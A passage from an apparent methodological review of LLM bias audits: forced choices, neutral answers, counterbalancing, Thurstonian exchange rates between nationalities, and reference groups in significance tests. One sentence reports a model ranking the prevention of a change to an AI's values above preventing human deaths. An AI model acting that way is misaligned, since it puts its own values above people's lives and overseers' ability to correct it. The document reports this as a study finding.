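Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training a Llama model to give both versions the same ratings. This reduced the effect size for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement was less consistent when it rated them together. A developer who checked only separate ratings could overestimate how well the training had worked.

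Khan and colleagues found a similar difference between formats when models judged cover letters. They had GPT-4o rewrite letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models either to compare two versions or to rate each one separately. The format significantly changed the measured preference on three of six cultural dimensions, and direct comparisons tended to produce more extreme scores.

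Making a group comparison obvious is not always enough to reduce bias. The transparent sets produced equal splits and ties, but when Kondapally and colleagues labelled each tweet's dialect in the side-by-side format, the gaps grew for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. This is probably because the two tweets differ in wording, which gives a model something to compare, while two applications that differ only in a name give it no other basis for a distinction. If so, an auditor cannot assume that equal treatment of identical applications will carry over to people who write differently.

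### Allowing the model to say "no preference"

Khan and colleagues tested how much GPT-4o's unequal valuation of lives by nationality depended on Mazeika and colleagues' forced choices. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, using every pair from the 11 countries in the original analysis. One version of the question had a five-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle. The other had four points and no neutral answer.

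With the five-point scale, GPT-4o answered "no preference" for every pair, so every country received the same score, but with the four-point scale the scores formed a hierarchy. The four-point scale makes weak preferences look substantial because its mildest answers are "somewhat prefer". If the answers are scored from 0 to 1, the two "somewhat prefer" answers score 0.33 and 0.67. A country that GPT-4o chose by the slightest margin in every comparison would therefore score 0.67, and one that it always rejected by the same margin would score 0.33.

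In reply to the general complaint about forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model can express indifference by always answering "A" or always "B". For instance, when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. When the sum was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. It seems to have stuck to one letter only when the two options were about equally attractive. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and doing so made the fitted scores better at predicting held-out choices.

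This reply does not fully answer Khan and colleagues. They also asked about each pair in both orders, and the hierarchy remained. If GPT-4o had shown indifference only by choosing the same letter in both orders, the averages would have been equal.

But Khan and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute the exchange rates either, because it compared one life with one life. A model might have a faint preference that affects its choice only when the options are otherwise equal. Such a preference would have no effect once one option saved more people, so it could not produce a ratio of ten to one. To challenge the ratio directly, they would have had to offer the neutral answer when the numbers of lives were unequal.

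### When averaging hides the problem

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) object to averaging results from both option orders, because a model that ignores the options and always answers "B" will also produce an even split. They compare it to a student who marks the first answer to every question without reading the exam. If the examiner reverses the options on half the exams, the student appears perfectly balanced.

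The table shows how this could happen with the earlier question about emergency housing. The auditor asks each invented model the question 40 times, with refugees as option A in half the prompts and option B in the other half.

| Model | Picks refugees as option A | Picks refugees as option B | Total for refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Always answers "B" | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% |
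| Prefers refugees and leans towards "B" | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 80% |

We can tell the first model from the second by the results for each order, but not by the totals. Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model's most frequent letter stays the same after the options swap places. In their design, a truly indifferent model would by chance appear stuck on a letter in about a third of the questions.

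Nine models answered 18 dilemmas that had no clear right answer. Claude Opus 4.8 kept choosing the same letter in 11 of them when accessed through Anthropic's command-line tool. That number fell to 7 with direct access, and to 4 when the model could reason first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept choosing the same letter in all 18 dilemmas without reasoning and in 4 with it. On a scale from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (complete consistency), DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

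Many of the even splits therefore didn't show stable indifference, because the same models took a side under other settings. Won and colleagues claim only that the earlier answers were uninformative, not that the answers with reasoning reveal the models' true values. Mazeika and colleagues' example with the car suggests that an auditor can test for indifference by making one option much better and checking whether the model still repeats its letter. If it picks the better option in both orders, it was probably close to indifferent before. If it keeps giving the same letter, it isn't responding to the options.

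### What a neutral answer means

A model that answers "no preference" may have none, or it may have learned in training to answer sensitive questions this way, regardless of how it treats groups in other tasks. In that case, an audit that accepts neutral answers may measure the model's reticence rather than its preferences.

Evidence from a related field suggests that neutral answers can be informative. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. The study dropped those answers, ranked the values using the rest, and compared this ranking with one based on the models' forced choices in realistic dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about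 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that the models mostly gave neutral answers when their preference was weak, and that forcing a choice in those cases had added noise.

When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models gave so few definite answers that their rankings were unreliable. An auditor who allows neutral answers should report how many there were, because a ranking based on the 5% of answers that weren't neutral would be weak evidence about the model. These comparisons also concerned abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and training may have made models more reticent about race or nationality.

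Lukk considered three explanations for the equal splits in transparent sets. The models may have recognised that they were being tested, they may have learned to respond this way to prompts that resemble published bias tests, or they may have recognised that a name is irrelevant to need. Lukk noted that the models rarely split equally when the requests differed in the cause of the hardship, which suggests training aimed at race and gender in particular. But the cause of hardship may seem relevant to who should get help, so a hobby, which is as irrelevant as a name, is a better control. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study treated hobbies and names alike.

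Several tests would help to separate a real lack of preference from a learned answer.

| Test | If the model has no preference | If it has only learned to answer "equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lives against one, with a neutral answer available | It saves the ten, whatever their nationality | It may answer "no preference" when nationalities differ |
| The same groups in a disguised task | The groups fare equally | Gaps may appear |
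| Candidates who differ only in an irrelevant detail | It ties them as often as it ties racial groups | It ties racial groups more often |
| Versions from before and after safety training | Any rise in neutral answers comes with smaller gaps in disguised tasks | Neutral answers rise, but the gaps remain |

The first test needs a control in which all eleven people come from the same country. If the model still answers "no preference", it may be refusing to weigh lives by number, regardless of nationality. The last test requires access to the training process. Lukk suggests using a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training data and methods as well as the finished model.

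Even with a clear result, the right format would depend on the audit's purpose. A hospital with one free bed cannot accept "no preference" as an answer, so a faint preference that appears only in forced choices could affect every close decision. A chatbot asked about the worth of different nationalities can say they are equal, so an audit that forbids this answer misrepresents what users will see.

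### Matching the format to the use

The auditor should start from the decision that the model will make and copy its format.

| How people will use the model | Suitable format | What the result can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| To score or approve applications as they arrive | One at a time, with the same scale or yes-or-no answer | How the model would rank the same applicants together |
| To rank a shortlist | Side by side, with applications that differ in content and the product's own rule on ties | Whether a gap would appear in separate scores |
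| To divide a budget | Shares of a fixed sum among differing requests | Whether the model would approve each request by itself |
| To choose one of two people when a tie is impossible | Forced choice in both orders, with results for each order | Whether the model would volunteer a preference |
| To answer questions about groups | Open or multiple-choice questions that allow a neutral answer | How the model treats those groups in other tasks |

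Transparent sets have a narrower use. They can show that a model treats identical applications unequally even when the comparison is obvious, as Grok 4.20 did with Lukk's aid requests. Passing shows only that a model can treat identical text equally.

Ratings are also a poor substitute for decisions. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models gave Black job applicants slightly higher ratings than White applicants but shortlisted them 0.2 percentage points less often, a difference well within the margin of error. If a product scores applicants separately and then sorts them, the auditor should do the same and compare the share of each group above the cut-off.

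An audit's technical settings should also match the employer's. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear change when models submitted their decisions through a software function instead of as text. But when they turned on reasoning for two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. That test was small and exploratory, but it is a reason to audit a model with reasoning on if the employer will use it that way.

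## Turning choices into exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues calculated an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life from thousands of GPT-4o's one-letter answers. They fitted a score to each outcome and then a curve to each country's scores. GPT-4o never stated the rate itself. The rate depends on the shape of the curve, the other groups in the item pool and how the model interprets the question, as well as on the model's view of the two countries.

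### From letters to scores

The auditor starts with a set of goods, such as lives saved in different countries, and a set of quantities. Each combination of a good and a quantity is one outcome, for example the rescue of 600 Christians from terminal illness. The auditor describes two outcomes to the model as observations about the world and asks which implied state of the world it would prefer. All the outcomes go into one pool, so comparing 11 countries at ten quantities each gives 110 outcomes and 5,995 possible pairs.

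By default, Mazeika and colleagues asked the model about 2*n* log₂ *n* pairs for *n* outcomes. For a pool of 110, that is about 1,490 pairs, or a quarter of all possible pairs. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. Their algorithm starts with random pairs, fits provisional scores, and then favours pairs of outcomes with close scores and few comparisons so far. Adding a country to the pool can therefore change which questions the model gets about the other countries.

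They then fit a Thurstonian model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. It treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own average μ and variance σ². The model picks *x* over *y* whenever the draw for *x* is higher, which happens with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

The function Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose *x* has an average of 1.0, *y* has an average of 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5. The square root of the summed variances is then 1, and Φ(0.5) is 69%. If both variances were 2, the same gap between the averages would give only 60%. The Bradley–Terry model has no variances, so a given gap between two scores always gives the same probability.

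In the main experiment with 500 outcomes, scores fitted to GPT-4o's answers correctly predicted its choice in 92% of the pairs left out of the fit. Scores fitted to random answers were right 50% of the time. But the outcomes range from an asteroid strike to a gift of ten dollars, so many of the predictions must have been easy. The 92% is therefore weak evidence that the scores are accurate for close choices between two nationalities.

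### From scores to ratios

The scores so far belong to separate outcomes, such as ten Japanese lives or 100 American lives. To convert between groups, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve to each group's scores:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

Here *N* is the number of people. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so *b* is the score of one person. The slope *a* measures how much the score rises with *N*, and each doubling of *N* adds 0.69*a*. Every group has its own *a* and *b*. Mazeika and colleagues drop any group that the curve fits badly, with a mean squared error above 0.05, so their chart shows exchange rates only for the groups where the method worked.

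The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers of people at which two curves are equally high. For groups P and Q,

*N*(Q) = exp( (*a*(P) ln *N*(P) + *b*(P) − *b*(Q)) / *a*(Q) ).

Suppose group P has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and group Q has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5. One person from P scores 0. Q scores 0 when the natural logarithm of its number of people is −1, so one person from P is equivalent to about 0.37 people from Q. A hundred people from P score 4.61, and it takes about 3,700 people from Q to reach that score.

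| People from P | Equal number from Q | Q for each P | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | Q |
| 10 | 37 | 3.7 | P |
| 100 | 3,700 | 37 | P |
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 368 | P |

The favoured group changes at just under three people. Using the same two curves, an auditor who reports the rate for one person would conclude that the model favours Q, while an auditor who reports the rate for 100 would conclude that it strongly favours P. Some of the table is also extrapolated, because an auditor can't ask a model about 0.37 of a person, and an audit that stops at 1,000 people collects no answers about 368,000.

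The problem disappears if the two curves have the same slope, because the ratio is then exp((*b*(P) − *b*(Q)) / *a*) at every quantity. But the ratio still depends on the slope, *a*. If the model picks one person from P over one person from Q 69% of the time, the gap is 0.5 when the two variances add up to 1, but that gap gives a different ratio for each value of *a*.

| Slope *a* | Picks ten people over one from the same group | Exchange rate between P and Q |
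|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 12 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 148 to 1 |

A mild preference between groups can therefore produce a huge ratio if the model's choices depend little on the number of people. This makes ratios in the thousands, like the one Arctotherium calculated for ICE agents from Claude Haiku 4.5's scores, especially suspect. An auditor can check by asking the model to choose between one person and ten from the same country. If it often picks the one, the exchange rate mostly reflects how little numbers affect its choices. Publishing the slopes lets readers check this too.

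The last step combines what Mazeika and colleagues call "forward and backward comparisons". They describe it in one sentence, without a formula, and add that the resulting rates are reciprocal, so that if one P equals half a Q, one Q equals two P. When the slopes are unequal, the two calculations do not give reciprocal rates by themselves. In the example, starting from one P gives 0.37 Q, but starting from one Q gives 1.65 P, which implies that one P equals 0.61 Q. Using the geometric mean of 0.37 and 0.61, which is 0.47, would make the rates reciprocal, and Mazeika and colleagues use geometric means elsewhere to combine rates from several models. If they did the same here, readers cannot tell from the published rate whether the two directions disagreed. Anyone who needs the exact rule has to look for it in their published code.

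### GPT-4o's countries and religions

Mazeika and colleagues expressed the country results, including the ten-to-one ratio, relative to Japan, though any country could serve as the reference. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* gives the full order, from most to least valued: Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. Nigerian lives counted roughly 20 times as much as American lives. In a separate analysis of religions, about ten Christian lives were valued the same as one atheist life.

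The countries run roughly from poorer to richer. GPT-4o may have associated nationality with need, much as many people prefer to give to charities in poor countries. That would still treat two people with the same illness unequally, but it is a different fault from hostility to Americans, and a developer would have to correct it differently. The exchange rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an auditor could do so by stating in each option that all the patients have the same income and access to care.

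Mazeika and colleagues note that models deny ranking one group's lives above another's when asked directly. The researchers regard the exchange rates as preferences that only many comparisons can reveal. But a pattern that appears only after fitting could also come from the fitting.

### How a third group can create a preference

Suppose a model splits evenly between groups A and B, picks A over C 90% of the time, and picks B over C 70% of the time. An auditor who asks only about A and B finds no preference. Another auditor asks about all three pairs equally often and fits the Bradley–Terry model, which gives scores of 1.55 for A, 1.24 for B and 0 for C.

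| Pair | Model's answers | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 58% |
| A over C | 90% | 82% |
| B over C | 70% | 78% |

No set of scores can match all three answers. If A and B have equal scores, they must do equally well against C, and they don't. The best fit matches each group's average win rate, which is 70% for A and 60% for B. A's average is higher only because of the comparisons with C, so adding C to the pool gives A a higher score than B, even though the model does not prefer A when it chooses between them.

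The curve can then magnify this small preference. If each unit of ln *N* adds 0.3 to the score, the gap of 0.31 between A and B becomes an exchange rate of nearly three to one. A newspaper could report that the model values one A as much as three B, although it picked each half the time when choosing directly between them.

The Thurstonian model is less prone to this error. It can match all three percentages and still give A and B the same average by giving B a much larger variance. This pulls all of B's results towards 50%, including its result against C. But it works only if B also does better than A against outcomes that the AI model prefers to both. If A does better against those outcomes too, the fit has to give A a higher average. A large pool contains many such comparisons, and the fit has only one variance per outcome with which to reconcile them.

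The 58% may still be useful. A developer might have trained a model to treat A and B equally whenever they appear together, and comparisons with C could then reveal a difference that doesn't show up when A and B are compared directly. An auditor should therefore report the direct answers next to the fitted prediction for every pair of groups. The auditor can also refit the scores several times without collecting new answers, leaving out a different group each time. If the ratio between A and B changes a lot when C is left out, the published ratio depends partly on the choice to include C.

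### Spelling out who dies

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic reran its published code with one change to the question. The original prompt offers a choice between, for example, saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims, and the model has to infer what happens to the group it doesn't choose. The critic made both outcomes explicit, so that the choice was between 600 Christians surviving while 500 Muslims die and 500 Muslims surviving while 600 Christians die.

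| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original prompt | Both outcomes spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| One Nigerian life, in Japanese lives | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| One American life, in Japanese lives | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| One Muslim life, in atheist lives | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| One Christian life, in atheist lives | 0.17 | 0.73 |

One Japanese life went from equalling 6.2 American lives to 1.7, and one atheist life went from equalling 5.9 Christian lives to 1.4. The critic was not sure that this last ratio differed from one to one. The order within each set stayed the same. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave about six to one, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had reported about ten to one. The critic read the probabilities of the two letters directly instead of sampling answers, but did not think this made much difference.

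The critic suggested that the model may treat the options as two pieces of news rather than as alternatives, where choosing one means losing the other. GPT-4o-mini had once chosen $30 over saving a Muslim from terminal illness, and its explanation mentioned the benefits of the money but never that the person would die. This example was unreliable, since Mazeika got the opposite answer every time and the critic's own repeats ranged from favouring the money to strongly favouring the life. When the critic spelled out both outcomes, GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 99.9% of the time.

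If the options are news, a model could prefer a report about one country to the same report about another and still value people in both countries equally. The critic gave the example of malaria. A report that doctors saved a Nigerian from malaria is good news, because malaria is common in Nigeria, but the same report about someone in the United States is partly bad news, because it suggests an outbreak.

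Mazeika replied that the prompts were meant to work this way. The model compares the states of the world implied by two observations, relative to some assumed starting point, and the observations need not be mutually exclusive. Rewording the prompt changes the implied states, so the scores should change too. On malaria, Mazeika pointed out that terminal illness occurs everywhere and does not suggest an outbreak. The team had also tried adding that the patients would otherwise die, in case the model was reacting to each country's quality of health care, and found that the sizes of the ratios barely changed.

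These replies support the scores better than they support the headline claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. A score for a state of the world may well depend on what else the model assumes about that world, but the headline claim describes a choice in which saving one group means losing the other. The reworded prompt presents that choice more directly, and it produced a much smaller ratio. Mazeika later argued that the original prompts do imply such a choice. That argument is hard to reconcile with the first reply, and it would leave the drop from 6.2 to 1.7 unexplained.

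In their paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues list the unstated starting point as a limitation. Their example is a model that treats cancer as already cured, and so assigns little value to news of a cure. They conclude that scores from different models are not perfectly comparable, although they found little distortion in practice. The same limitation applies to any table that compares exchange rates across models.

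The rewording may also have made the model's choices depend more on the number of people, because it mentions each number twice, once as survivors and once as deaths. That would raise the slope *a* and shrink every ratio, even if the model's preference between nationalities stayed the same. Publishing the slopes for both wordings would show how much of the change came from a change in slope.

### Money in the pool, and reasoning

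The pool for these experiments also contained sums of money for the model to receive. Mazeika called these background outcomes and described them as a measuring stick that makes the other outcomes' scores more precise. They made little difference in the terminal-illness experiment because nearly all of them ranked at the bottom. This is plausible, since if a model always prefers a life to a sum of money, comparing the two doesn't show which lives it prefers. Money would matter more in a pool where it ranked close to the groups, as C did to A and B.

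The dollar amounts also give a rough check on the fit. The critic noticed that the fitted scores sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although models choose the larger amount when asked directly. Mazeika attributed these errors to noise from asking about only some of the pairs, and had found that asking about every pair put the amounts mostly in the right order. The critic suggested building in the assumption that more of a good thing is better. An auditor could assume the same about lives, after checking with a few direct questions that the model prefers saving more people.

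In a further concession, Mazeika, the lead author, wrote that letting the model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to one. He said the team would soon add these results to the paper. The main text of the NeurIPS version doesn't include them, so it gives no figures for how reasoning affects the ten-to-one ratio. Such figures would be important, since many people now use models that reason by default. The main text summarizes the exchange rates briefly, with details in an appendix, and still describes them as revealing "concerning biases".

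Smaller ratios would not necessarily be stable. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, had five models choose which of two groups, such as Americans and Nigerians, to save from death, with one to ten people in each group. They then added a short cue in favour of one group, such as a sentence stating which group the user would rather save. On average, a cue moved a group's share of the choices by 15 percentage points, while repeating the same question moved it by 1.1.

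Reasoning weakened the effect of the user's stated preferences and of emotional appeals, but it greatly strengthened the effect of showing the model three example choices. Blandfort and colleagues also found that in 44% of the cases where a model had no detectable preference without a cue, the cue for one group had a significantly different effect from the matching cue for the other.

A 15-point shift in choices can greatly change the exchange rate. Moving from an even split to 65% raises the log-odds by 0.62. With the slope of 0.3 from the three-group example, that would turn a one-to-one exchange rate into nearly eight to one.

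### Changing the task around the question

An audit of places seems to contradict the country result. Kerche and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million pairwise questions about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods, according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026). The 311 different questions ranged from measurable facts to matters of taste. GPT-4o-mini systematically favoured places in the Global North, the mostly rich countries that include the United States, Japan and most of Europe. Its answers were 97% consistent when the two places swapped positions in the question, and the larger GPT-4o gave nearly the same results.

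Yet GPT-4o placed Nigerian lives first and American lives last. Both findings can be true, because a model can rate rich countries as better places and still prefer to save people in poor ones. A claim that GPT-4o "favours" a nationality is incomplete until it specifies what the model was choosing. The high consistency in Kerche and colleagues' audit shows that their questions got repeatable answers, but not that other questions would give the same winners.

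Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such rankings survive a change of task. They asked six questions about 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South. Four of the questions were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people, and two were about democracy and life expectancy. Five models, from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered each one both as a standalone question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog. The models could reason briefly before choosing, and each answered 126,000 prompts.

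For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of tasks and found a significant difference in 37% of the comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 5%. In two controls run only on Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changing the sampling randomness did so in 5%. For that model, changing the task made a difference in 37% of cases.

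The overall tilt between North and South also varied by task. The gap between the two groups' average ranks shifted by 1.9 places on questions of taste and by 0.4 places on democracy and life expectancy. Compared with their averages across tasks, all five models leaned further towards the South when writing a video blog and further towards the North when the question stood alone. An audit that uses only bare questions would therefore find more favouritism towards the North than an audit of these writing tasks.

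The models also differed in which way they tilted. On questions of taste, the French model Mistral Small 4, the Chinese model Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaned towards the South. These results are evidence against a Northern bias being a general feature of language models, but they do not overturn Kerche and colleagues' ranking of GPT-4o-mini's answers, because that model was not among the five.

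Some of this variation may be appropriate, because a travel video blog and a school essay have different audiences, and a writer might reasonably choose different countries for each. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers the user wants. The practical consequence for an auditor is similar, because the user sees the same answer either way.

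### What the 2.47-fold shift measures

Trhlik and colleagues also repeated a smaller version of the utility experiment. They asked the models about every pair of 50 outcomes, which included deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money and animals saved. For each pair, they calculated an exchange rate under each of the five tasks and divided the largest rate by the smallest. The median ratio, averaged over the five models, was 2.47.

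Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently from Mazeika and colleagues. They set the score of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's score by the other's. If averting a death scores 1.2 in one region and 1.0 in another, their rate is 1.2. Under Mazeika and colleagues' curve, with a slope of 0.3, the same gap would make one life in the first region equal to 1.9 in the second. The 2.47 therefore can't be used to scale the ten-to-one ratio up to 25 or down to four.

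Two features of the measure also push it upwards. The largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, so some of the shift would appear even if the task had no effect. When an outcome scores close to "no change", dividing by its score also produces very large and unstable ratios. For Mistral, one pair in 20 shifted by a factor of more than 155. Small scores are probably less of a problem when averted deaths and other life-saving outcomes are compared with gifts of $1 million or $100 million, because large sums should score well above zero, but the exchange rate in that comparison still changed by a factor of about 1.9 between tasks.

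### Order, size or neither

The broad order of outcomes stays much the same under these changes. Across all 50 outcomes, the rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Mazeika and colleagues found similarly high correlations between scores when they translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors or relabelled the options. But these correlations mostly reflect differences between kinds of outcome, such as a nuclear war and a gift of money, so two countries could swap ranks without changing the correlation much.

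The order within a single category is less stable across tasks, and how stable it is depends on the model. For outcomes about human life, the lowest correlation between any two tasks was 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.59 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.42 for Qwen3. These outcomes included added years of life as well as averted deaths, so the correlations do not measure the ranking of regions alone. Even Claude's ranking of these outcomes against those in another category changed with the task. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked stopping a change to an AI's values above preventing a death for six of the seven regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog, and for none in the other tasks.

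For GPT-4o, the order of nationalities and religions stayed the same when the question was reworded to spell out who dies, at least for the groups with published figures from both versions. That is moderate evidence of a real ordering, but only in forced choices, since GPT-4o answered "no preference" for every pair of countries when Khan and colleagues allowed it. The size of the ratio did change, with estimates of how many American lives equal one Japanese life running from about ten to 1.7. Mazeika expects reasoning to bring them closer still to one. The claim that models in general favour the Global North does not hold, because the direction of the preference changes with the model.

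An auditor can measure a ratio without fitting a curve or including a third group. The auditor asks the model to choose between one Japanese person and increasing numbers of Americans, presenting the options in both orders, and finds the number of Americans at which the model chooses each option half the time. The table shows invented results.

| Americans against one Japanese person | Model saves the Japanese person |
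|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 16% |

The even split lies just above two Americans, so the ratio is about 2.2 to 1. If the fitted curves for the same model gave 10 to 1, the direct choices would contradict them, and the auditor should report the smaller figure and look for the fault in the fit. The auditor should then repeat the series with the deaths stated explicitly, with reasoning on, and within a task that resembles the intended use. If the ratio is 2.2 in one version and 1.1 in another, the auditor should publish both figures with their wordings. If the model saves the single Japanese person about as often against ten Americans as against one, it isn't responding to the numbers, and the auditor should not publish a ratio.

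## Choosing the baseline for bias

An exchange rate compares two groups, so an auditor who publishes a list of rates has to give one group, the reference group, the value 1. The auditor must also choose a standard, the result that would count as no bias. For example, an auditor who uses Japan as the reference group could ask whether the model values every nationality equally or whether its rates match those that people give. "Baseline" can mean either the reference group or the standard, and many auditors never say which standard they used.

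### The same rates against three references

In the critic's rerun of the GPT-4o audit with the original wording, one Nigerian life equalled 1.87 Japanese lives and one American life equalled 0.16 Japanese lives. To use a different country as the reference, the auditor divides every rate by that country's rate.

| Country | Against Japan | Against the United States | Against the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
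| Nigeria | 1.87 | 11.7 | 2.80 |
| Japan | 1 | 6.25 | 1.50 |
| United States | 0.16 | 1 | 0.24 |

The ratio between any two countries is the same in every column, but each column could lead to a different headline. A newspaper could report from the first column that GPT-4o values an American at a sixth of a Japanese person, or from the second that GPT-4o values one Nigerian as much as nearly twelve Americans. The third column suggests that GPT-4o undervalues Americans and overvalues everyone else.

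The geometric mean is the cube root of the three rates multiplied together, or 0.67. An ordinary average would be a poor reference because it depends on which way round the auditor writes the rates. The three rates against Japan average 1.01, which makes a Japanese life look about average. But the auditor could also list how many people from each country equal one Japanese person: 0.53 Nigerians, 1 Japanese and 6.25 Americans. Those numbers make a Japanese life look worth 2.6 times the average. With the geometric mean, a Japanese life comes out at 1.50 times the reference whichever way the rates are written.

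Any average still depends on which countries are included. If the auditor leaves out the United States, the largest gap falls from 11.7 to 1.87. Japan falls from 1.50 times the geometric mean to 0.73 times, so it seems disfavoured instead of favoured, although GPT-4o's preference between Nigerians and Japanese hasn't changed. A single country is a steadier reference, because GPT-4o values one Nigerian life at 1.87 Japanese lives whichever other countries are included, apart from any change caused by refitting the scores. The safest course is to publish the rate for every pair and name both countries whenever a ratio appears.

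### Reference groups and significance tests

Changing the reference group doesn't change the ratios, but it can change which results are statistically significant. Standard regression software tests each group only against the reference group. Suppose a model says "yes" to 47% of applicants from group A, 50% from group B and 53% from group C, based on 1,000 answers per group. The standard error of the difference between any two groups is about 2.2 percentage points.

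If B is the reference, A and C each differ from it by 3 points, or 1.3 standard errors, and the table shows no significant gaps. If A is the reference, C is 6 points higher, or 2.7 standard errors, and the table shows one significant gap. An omnibus test avoids this problem by checking whether a single shared rate could plausibly have produced all three results. Its p-value here is 0.027 whichever group is the reference, which is fairly good evidence that the three rates are not all the same.

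A small reference group makes every comparison less precise. Cutting the reference group from 1,000 answers to 100, while the other groups keep 1,000 each, raises the standard error of each comparison from 2.2 points to 5.2, and only gaps of about 10 points or more are then significant. The comparisons also share the reference group's sampling error, so if its rate happens to come out 5 points too low, every other group will look 5 points more favoured than it is.

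The choice of reference group can also distort a comparison between two models. Political scientists met the same problem in conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented profiles, such as election candidates, whose features vary at random. Researchers usually report how much each feature raises or lowers support relative to a reference category, then compare these effects between subgroups of respondents, such as left-wing and right-wing voters. Using examples from published articles, Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) showed in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that the choice of reference category can determine the sign, size and significance of the differences between subgroups.

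In an audit, the models take the place of the subgroups. The table shows how often two invented models choose applicants from three groups.

| Group | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 35% |
| B | 55% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

Models 1 and 2 both choose group C exactly half the time. With A as the reference, though, belonging to C adds 5 points in Model 1 and 15 in Model 2, so Model 2 seems to favour C more. With B as the reference, belonging to C subtracts 5 points in Model 1 and 15 in Model 2, so Model 2 seems to favour C less.

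Leeper and colleagues recommend reporting marginal means, which are the plain percentages in the table, along with an omnibus test of whether the subgroups differ. This works well when the model judges applicants one at a time. In forced choices, the percentages also depend on which rivals are in the item pool, so marginal means from two audits are comparable only if both audits use the same pool.

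A group can also serve as its own baseline. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, and varied the nationalities of the user and the other party. It compared requests in which someone from China stood to lose power with matching requests in which the user was from China, and detected no net bias for or against China in that comparison.

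However, a comparison with the United States shows two effects. When users wanted to take power from someone, the odds of refusal were 1.36 times as high for Chinese users as for American users. They were also 1.46 times as high when the person who would lose power was Chinese rather than American. Because the first effect disadvantages Chinese users and the second protects Chinese targets, they roughly cancel when China is its own reference, even though Chinese users still get more refusals than Americans.

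### The impact ratio

A convention in US employment law sets the reference group, so auditors don't choose it. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, where a hiring procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio.

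Because the reference is whichever group did best, a small group can change the results for all the others. In one invented example, an employer's tool passes the four-fifths rule until the auditor adds a third category.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Ratio with two categories | Ratio with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 250 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Black | 400 | 168 | 42% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
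| Pacific Islander | 30 | 18 | 60% | none | 1.00 |

The tool treats Black applicants exactly as before, but their ratio falls below 0.80. This new verdict depends on very few people, because if the tool had rejected three of the 18 successful Pacific Islanders, their rate would have been 50% and the Black applicants' ratio would have stayed at 0.84. The 8-point gap between White and Black applicants is a better guide. It is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the third category does not affect it.

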